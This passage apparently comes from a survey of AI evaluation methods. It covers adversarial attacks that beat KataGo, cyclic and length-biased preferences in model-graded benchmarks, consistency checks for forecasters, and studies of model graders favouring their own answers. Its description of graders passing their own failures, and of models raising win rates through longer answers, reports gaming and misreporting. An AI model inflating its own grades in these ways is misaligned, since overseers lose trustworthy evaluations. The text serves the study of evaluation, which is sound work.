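| KataGo 2022, no defence | First cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | First cyclic adversary | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | Retrained adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
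| KataGo May 2024, more again | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment shows most clearly how results against earlier opponents can mislead. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker from outside those rounds then beat it in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The defence had some value, because the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the ninth-round attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the defender's compute.

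Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays an equal with the same habits has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose, and both sides can misjudge the same position without either exploiting the other's mistake. Their evidence is indirect. The attack works on several Go programs, and the result with a vision transformer shows that the usual type of network is not the cause, which leaves the training method as a likely one. They did not train a Go program by a different method to check, and they note that some other network design might still solve the problem.

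### Language models and frozen answers

For language models, the counterpart of an old checkpoint is a file of its answers. AlpacaEval, which became widely used in 2023 and 2024, had models answer a fixed set of instructions. A model grader compared each answer with a frozen one from a baseline model, and the score was the win rate. In the version that Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both supplied the frozen answers and did the grading. (Whether such a grader favours its own answers is a separate problem.)

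A frozen baseline avoids the chain of ratings, because every new version faces the same opponent. But the comparison becomes less sensitive as models improve. A rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to 35 Elo points, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 92. With 400 comparisons per version, both rises are about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. So a model that already beats the baseline 95% of the time has to gain more than two and a half times as many Elo points to produce equally strong evidence. At some point the evaluator has to freeze a stronger set of answers, and it is sensible to run a few versions against both sets to link the old and new scores.

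A model grader adds problems that Go does not have, because it may reward something other than quality. In AlpacaEval, it rewarded length. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes how a model could raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction that raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But the correction was incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one small model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length that the prompt asked for. That is a difference of 54 Elo points, more than AlphaGo Zero's gate required.

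Model graders can also introduce cycles. Xu and colleagues took sets of three models and had a grader compare their answers to the same instruction, in both orders. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every set. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was apparently doing little better than guessing. The figure for similar models is the relevant one here, since successive versions of a model are usually similar.

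Most of these cycles disappeared when the results were averaged. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. But the other models ranked in a different order when the baseline was Llama 3 70B than when it was Claude 3 Opus. Position bias caused part of the problem, but cycles remained even when the grader compared each pair in both orders. According to *ELSPR* (2025), trying six different grader prompts helped only a little.

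Some cycles may not be errors. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that human preferences form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a third of graders care most about accuracy and rank three assistants A, B, C from best to worst. Another third care most about tone and rank them B, C, A, and the rest care most about brevity and rank them C, A, B. Each grader is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A company that released A, then C, then B, then A again would see a 67% win rate at every update. The three updates would add up to a gain of 361 Elo points, even though the company would be offering the same assistant it started with.

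*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single language model's choices may also reflect several consistent orderings mixed together. Most earlier work treated the resulting cycles as noise around one ordering, but the paper reports that a model with several orderings predicts the choices better. It may be hard to know whether these orderings are the real ones, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different preferences in a mixed group of graders. To identify them, graders have to rank at least three answers at once. A team with three or more versions could ask for such rankings, or at least report separate win rates for accuracy, tone and length.

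### Choosing the opponents

The simplest improvement on comparing each version with the last is to compare it with every version in a pool of older ones. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this exposes the lack of progress as soon as the pool contains one version of each type, because every version then averages 50%. Evaluators usually turn the results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version one strength and fits all the strengths to the results together. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, in which the chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths. For the rock-paper-scissors players, it would give three equal ratings, which correctly show no progress but predict a 50% win rate for matches where the actual rate is 58%. A team should therefore publish the table of win rates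 along with the ratings.

Xu and colleagues tested a pool in which every model was compared with every other. The correlation of their ranking with Chatbot Arena's rose from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another. This is a modest gain for a lot of extra grading. They also propose a scheme that reduces the number of comparisons by matching a new model mainly against those of similar strength. A model added to a pool of 20 then needs about five opponents instead of all of them.

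*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that true Elo ratings give more weight to recent games, which makes sense for people because their strength changes. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so Bradley-Terry, which weights all results equally, is the better choice for comparing versions. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also uses Bradley-Terry and borrows only Elo's range of numbers. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so somebody has to fix the zero point. LMArena did this by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a permanent rating of 1,114, and a developer can do the same with an old version that stays in the pool. Small gaps between ratings deserve little trust. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), which describes LMArena's fixed rating, found that removing a few votes could change the top of a ranking.

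A pool of old versions can't reveal a weakness that they all share. Wang and colleagues' attack on the latest KataGo also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, so matches between those two versions would probably never have exposed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues' defender beat a series of past attackers and then lost to a new one. A stronger test is to freeze the new version and train a fresh opponent against it. *GARIP* (2026) uses this test on several simple games to compare self-play training methods. Using a running average of past versions as the reference made programs harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles through the same strategies, but ordinary self-play did best in a game without such cycles. The equivalent for a language model is to have people or another model search for requests that the new version handles worse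 than the old one.

Developers can also test a program against outside opponents, and the results can surprise people who know it well. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with two extra stones. Win-probability software gave him a 99% chance at the start, but he lost the first game, and International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with that advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary. Three games are far too few to show how many stones he needs. Two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate of anywhere from about 10% to 99%, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with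 two stones.

The outside opponents for a language model are other companies' models and human professionals, whose work GDPval used as its reference. Their answers cost more to collect than old outputs and need replacing as the models improve. A developer could reasonably check every update against its old versions and save the outside comparisons for major releases, particularly those it plans to describe publicly as progress.

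## Checking a model's answers against its own other answers

Evaluators sometimes have no answer key. Nobody can grade a forecast for 2030 today, and no human plays chess well enough to say whether a superhuman program has judged a position correctly. An evaluator can still ask the model several related questions and check whether its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, since a team has to survive the group stage to win the cup. A *consistency check* like this one compares the model's answers with each other, and a program applies the rule, so the score doesn't depend on any grader's opinion.

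Consistency checks can find errors without an answer key, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. They can't show which one is wrong, and they can't certify that a model is accurate, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. A contradiction proves an error only if the questions are related in exactly the way the evaluator thinks. If two wordings of a question differ slightly in meaning, two different answers may both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written rewordings by hand but concede that they may have missed some faulty ones.

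### Turning a contradiction into a score

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and gives 55% to the event not happening. Each probability can serve as the price of a bet that pays $1 if it wins, so 60% becomes $0.60. Someone who buys both bets pays $1.15 and is certain to get back $1, so the seller makes $0.15 without risk. A set of bets that guarantees one side a profit is called a *Dutch book*. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules of probability.

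The 0.15 profit grows in proportion to the size of the bets, so *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) makes it usable as a score by capping the total stake at 1. Selling half a unit of each bet then guarantees 0.075. This is also the distance to the nearest consistent forecasts, since lowering both by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, makes them add up to 100%. With more than two questions, a computer searches for the most profitable combination of bets. For example, one model gave a share's return a 40% chance of falling in one range and a 38.33% chance of falling in an adjacent one, but an 81.67% chance of falling in either. Buying a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and selling a third of a unit of the combined bet guarantees about 0.011.

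Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let the prices move instead. A trader who moves an event's price from *p*₀ to *p* gains log *p* − log *p*₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with forecast *a* and its negation with forecast *b*, it works out as

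−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)),

which is 0.023 for 60% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% produce. Their score is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, because the difference between 1% and 11% is much larger in terms of odds than the difference between 50% and 60%.

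### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tested three kinds of model. The first was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the rules of chess imply that some positions must have equal ratings. For example, rotating the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and no castling. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions of this kind. Exchanging White's and Black's setups changed it by that much in only 0.01% of 400,000 positions from real games.

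Leela was thus consistent almost everywhere, but some exceptions were serious. In a position from a master-level game, it put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move that reduced that estimate to zero because it gave White a chance of checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases, as KataGo's strength in ordinary games was.

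The researchers put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The last two columns give the share of strong violations (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Rule | Example | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Women will or won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | Two phrasings of a question about banana exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
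| Running totals never fall, and records never get worse | Number of people who have climbed Everest by 2028 and by 2032 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Two related events, each forecast alone and given the other | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the three simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues also asked identical questions four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen with reworded questions.

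Lawyers often disagree about the right decision in a case, but some comparisons between cases are clear. For example, a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, using each suspect's original criminal record and ten altered versions. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In another test, a smaller model predicted whether court cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation.

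### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues investigated whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used questions about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. From these they built groups of related questions for ten consistency checks. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of them both with and without written reasoning.

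The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. The correlations below are between the sure-loss score and the Brier score, so a positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
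|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The negation check is the simplest to run, but it predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions. The conditional check had the strongest correlation, but its 0.92 is the highest of twenty such figures and probably overstates how well the check predicts accuracy. There were at most fifteen forecasters, so even the overall correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85. Part of the correlation also arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates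 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets, so consistency checks may add only a little information beyond an ordinary benchmark.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between consistency and accuracy in newer models. For each of 100 combinations of share and date, fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were given 60 days of the share's returns and estimated the chances of 14 overlapping outcomes for the next day, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Differences in consistency were statistically reliable for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for differences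 in Brier score. The study covered one narrow type of question, and the outcomes may have been in some models' training data, which would distort their accuracy figures.

The result also depends on how the evaluator asks. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its inconsistency nearly disappeared. An evaluator who wants to know how the model treats separate users therefore has to ask in separate sessions. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the contradictions worse, in some cases by a factor of ten. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier proposal by Andrews, recommends giving the model the same role throughout a set of questions, because it is not clear that answers in different roles ought to agree.

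The main advantage of consistency checks over accuracy scores is that they can be run before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B on returns ten years ahead and found an average guaranteed profit of 0.008, nearly four times the next-day figure. We don't know whether consistency is associated with accuracy over ten years, and the evidence from questions that resolved within a day or within months may not apply.

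### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks but provides no information. A check on conditional probabilities would catch this forecaster, because 50% for A and 50% for B given A require 25% for A and B together. But no number of consistency checks can show that a forecaster is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

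A model's answers can be consistent with each other because they all rely on the same error. If the model gives the wrong date for a treaty, its answers about who was in office at the time may all agree with that date.

Repeating one question and taking the commonest answer is a different method, although many papers call it "self-consistency". It removes random slips. If a model gets a problem right in 60% of attempts and its errors are scattered, the commonest of many answers will nearly always be right. But it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. (As a training reward, such a vote can also collapse, with the model learning to agree with itself instead of being right.)

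Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these stable mistakes are, counting a mistake as stable if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer unstable mistakes but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. A method that looks for disagreement between samples ranked an unstable mistake as more suspicious than a right answer 82% to 92% of the time, but did so for stable mistakes only 36% to 54% of the time, no better than chance. A different model was more useful for catching stable mistakes, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had one.

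Related questions can expose a stable mistake if the model doesn't carry it over from one question to the next. A model that always answers 60% to a question and 55% to its negation looks perfectly reliable when the questions are repeated, but it fails the negation check every time. GPT-OSS-120B was close to this, giving identical answers in all five repeats 95% of the time, so averaging the repeats did little to remove its contradictions.

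### Making a model more consistent

In theory, removing contradictions should help accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any inconsistent set of forecasts there is another set with a better total score, whichever events happen. For example, if a model gives an event a 60% chance and its negation 55%, changing these to 52.5% and 47.5% lowers the total squared error by about 0.011 whether or not the event occurs. The gain is small, and the guarantee covers only the total. If the event happens, the original 60% was the better forecast for it, and the improvement comes entirely from lowering the forecast for the negation.

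Paleka and colleagues built a program that makes such repairs automatically. It asks GPT-4o mini a question and its negation, adjusts the two probabilities so that they sum to 1, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. Four nested rounds cut negation violations on the news questions from 43% to 9%. But violations of the conditional check rose from 88% to 96%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, probably because the adjustment mixed in the model's less accurate forecasts for the negated questions. Making forecasts consistent across rewordings of a question instead improved the Brier score to 0.175.

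Training for consistency is riskier, because the model can learn to pass the checks without forecasting well. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models to be consistent across related questions, and combine this with ordinary training on known answers to prevent trivial solutions. They also mention experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

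*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports that training small models against sure-loss bets reduced their negation violations about a hundredfold, but that half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a training term for calibration, which means that events forecast at 70% should happen about 70% of the time, prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy. Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters achieved near-perfect consistency partly by being almost completely certain on most items. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and nobody appears to have tested the method on large models.

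A model can be well calibrated and still contradict itself. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even though their confidence looked well calibrated overall. Common methods of improving calibration left these contradictions unchanged. A developer who trains on consistency should therefore keep some consistency checks, and a set of questions with known outcomes, out of training.

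## How accurately a model grades its own answers, and whether it favours them

A team that finds contradictions in a model's answers but has no answer key can ask the model which answers are correct. The model can grade thousands of its own answers in the time an expert takes to grade a few. How useful those grades are depends on how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones, and on whether it grades its own answers more leniently than others.

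### When checking is easier than answering

The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a model is at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Self-grading can improve a model's results only on tasks where this gap is positive. A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve may take only a minute to check, but someone who doesn't know the year of a treaty can't confirm a proposed year.

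To measure the gap, an evaluator can have the model answer a set of questions, grade each of its answers as right or wrong, and discard the ones it rejects. The gap is the resulting rise in the share of right answers. It depends on the grader's *true-positive rate* *t*, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* *f*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share *p* of all the answers is right, the share among the accepted ones is

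*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and as a grader it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 90% of the wrong ones too, only 60% of the accepted answers are right, the same as without grading. The grader's accuracy alone can be misleading, because a grader that accepts every answer is right 60% of the time here but removes no errors.

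Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked Anthropic's models for the probability that an answer they had proposed was true. The larger models gave fairly well calibrated probabilities, and they judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their own other attempts at the question. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the answers of several families of open models improved when each model filtered them using its own grades. Relative to the room for improvement, this gain grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, but it was close to zero on questions of factual recall.

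Pombal and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the gap for some newer models on code. They had 12 models write programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and then had each model judge whether every program, including its own, would pass each of 5,685 tests. GPT-5's programs failed 337 of the tests (6%), and GPT-5 wrongly judged 128 of those failures (38%) as passes. Its overall accuracy implies that it correctly accepts about 97% of passing results. If that also holds for its own programs, about 2.4% of the results it accepts are wrong, compared with 6% before grading.

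Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, had much less to gain. Its programs failed 2,905 tests, and it wrongly passed 79% of those. Even if it accepted every test that its programs really passed, the share of right results would rise only from 49% to 55%. (These figures count tests. A program has to pass all of its tests to be correct, so the gain from using self-grades to choose between whole programs could be quite different.)

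### Deserved preference and favouritism

GPT-5 was a useful grader of its own code even though it missed more than a third of its failures. A separate question is whether it would have missed them in another model's code. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that wrote the better answer is right to prefer it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to questions from doctors. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the eight graders together put its answers first 69% of the time, so most of that preference may have been deserved.

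Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at criteria that an answer objectively fails, where there is no merit to reward. Their test works as follows:

1. Collect answers from several models to tasks whose criteria a program can check.
2. Have the grader mark each criterion as met or not met, for every answer.
3. Keep only the criteria that the answer really failed.
4. Work out how often the grader wrongly passed its own answers, and how often on average it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, leaving out its own family.
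5. Divide the first rate by the second.

A grader that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is.

### Twelve graders on three benchmarks

The 12 graders came from five families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were reliably so. On LiveCodeBench, eight were reliably above 1. The table shows some of the results and the underlying rates.

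| Benchmark | Grader | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) |
| IFEval | GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
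| HealthBench | GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, exactly the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its own. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so much higher because it rarely made this mistake with other models' code. Of the 17,722 tests that the ten unrelated models failed, it wrongly passed 252. This makes GPT-5 an unfair grader for a team comparing it with other companies' models. If a team only wants to catch bugs in GPT-5's code, the relevant figure is the 38%, not the ratio.

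At the other end, Gemma 3 4B has a ratio close to 1 on IFEval because it passes nearly everything, so it can hardly pass its own answers more often than others'. Reports of such a ratio should therefore include both rates. Strong models also leave few failures to test. GPT-5's answers failed only 32 criteria on IFEval, and it passed seven of those when grading itself, so its ratio there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5.

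HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. By this standard, six graders were reliably lenient towards themselves and four were reliably strict. To measure the effect on final scores, they took the difference between each grader's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted that grader's average difference across all models. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, which would not have changed its rank because it was already 8 points ahead of the next model. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points, as large as the gap between its reference score and that of Gemma 3 27B.

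These HealthBench figures probably understate the bias, because a model from each grader's family helped set the reference. When Pombal and colleagues excluded that family from the reference, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger on criteria that deduct points.

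On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also had the open models choose between two answers and give overall scores. Bias was much worse in the head-to-head choices than in overall scores or grading against a list of criteria, which were about equally biased. The researchers suggest that a grader may identify its own answer more easily when a rival's is beside it. This is a problem for anyone calculating win rates from head-to-head choices, which are the easiest format for a grader but also the most open to favouritism.

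### Someone else's wrong answer

The ratio can also mislead, because a strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot whoever made them. In the code experiment, 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from cases where the 12 graders as a group were right less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, whose failures were more obvious. Some of GPT-5's apparent leniency towards itself could therefore be due to the difficulty of the problems.

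Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by holding the question fixed. They take questions where the grader's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measure the probability that the grader chooses its own. They then replace its answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measure the probability that the grader chooses that one. Difficulty in judging the question affects both probabilities, so only the difference between them counts as self-preference.

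The first measurement alone, which earlier studies had used, can be badly misleading. A grader that picks at random chooses its own wrong answer half the time, and this measurement counts every such choice as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with the swap added, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of their results. MATH-500 consists of competition maths problems, and XSum consists of news articles to summarise.

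| Grader | Benchmark | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
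| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

For the two small models, almost all of the apparent bias came from uncertainty. The large models still showed a substantial bias on MMLU, and within the Qwen2.5 family it grew with each increase in model size. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest ones got so few questions wrong that some results are based on only 20 to 60 examples.

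Roytburg and colleagues write in their introduction that uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and in their conclusion that only 10.4% exceeds the control. Their tables support this. The abstract, however, could be read as saying that the results that survive the control cover 89.6% of the bias, which is nearly the opposite. The 89.6% figure appears to be an average of percentage reductions across graders and datasets. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the grader turned out to favour the other model's answer, and counting them as 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

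The second figure, from the abstract, is the 51% of "examples" that remain statistically significant. These examples are best understood as combinations of a grader and a dataset, and 28 of the 54 combinations in the results table stay significant. The figure does not mean that graders favour themselves in 51% of individual judgements, or that half of the bias is real.

Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5's code result by recalculating its ratio using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio fell from 20 to 12 against Qwen 3 235B, to 7 against gpt-oss-120B and to 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The margins of error are wide, but even the lowest plausible value is about 3. GPT-5 therefore seems to overlook its own failures more than other models' failures, but by a much smaller factor than the original ratio suggests.

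### Graders that mark themselves down

The negative differences in the last table are not unusual. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Each model answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers then paired answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point, so that neither was clearly better.

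Yang and colleagues had each model compare its own answer with another model's in both orders, and counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. To measure bias, they subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points.

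Seven of the 20 models also failed a basic competence test, which required picking the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Most of the 13 that passed were still biased. Six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the two scoring models disagreed by more than a quarter of a point on just over half of the answers, so "equal quality" is a loose description, although human experts agreed with the classification in 80% of deliberately difficult cases. Second, it's hard to see how the baseline could remove a grader's general preference for a certain length or style, as Yang and colleagues say it does. It corrects for graders whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but a model that prefers long answers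 and also writes them would still choose its own.

Ansari and colleagues found that all eight models they tested favoured their own answers. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, answered 620 questions that practising doctors in the United States had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the place a model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave that answer. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

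Opus 5's seemingly moderate bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum, because the other graders already placed its answers about second on average, so it could gain only about one place. The two Qwen models also favoured their own answers, despite their low win rates. They ranked their own answers above only 30% and 19% of their rivals', but the other graders placed those answers even lower.

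Raw scores were no better as a measure. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 less than the other graders did, but still ranked them above 94% of the competition. It evidently graded its own answers strictly and everyone else's even more strictly. This is probably the strongest argument for comparing ranks, or for subtracting a grader's average score as Pombal and colleagues did, before deciding whether it favours itself.

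Ansari and colleagues published these results before finishing their check by doctors, so the other seven models are the only standard. A grader that disagrees with those models about its own answer may be right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead compares graders with human preferences, on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of 12 pairings of a grader with answers from its own model family, the grader favoured those answers, particularly on overall quality and naturalness.

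The studies disagree about how common self-preference is, partly because they measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavours its own everyday answers in Yang and colleagues' test, is close to neutral on IFEval and HealthBench, and is 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures on code. Because a model's bias varies by task, teams have to measure it on their own kind of task.

### Why a model might favour itself

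*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models favour their own outputs because they recognise them. In its experiments with news summaries, models that were better at picking out their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and training a model to recognise its own text increased the preference. The paper also reports that a fine-tuned model slightly preferred its older outputs. If that result holds more widely, a new version that grades itself against its predecessor may not favour its own outputs.

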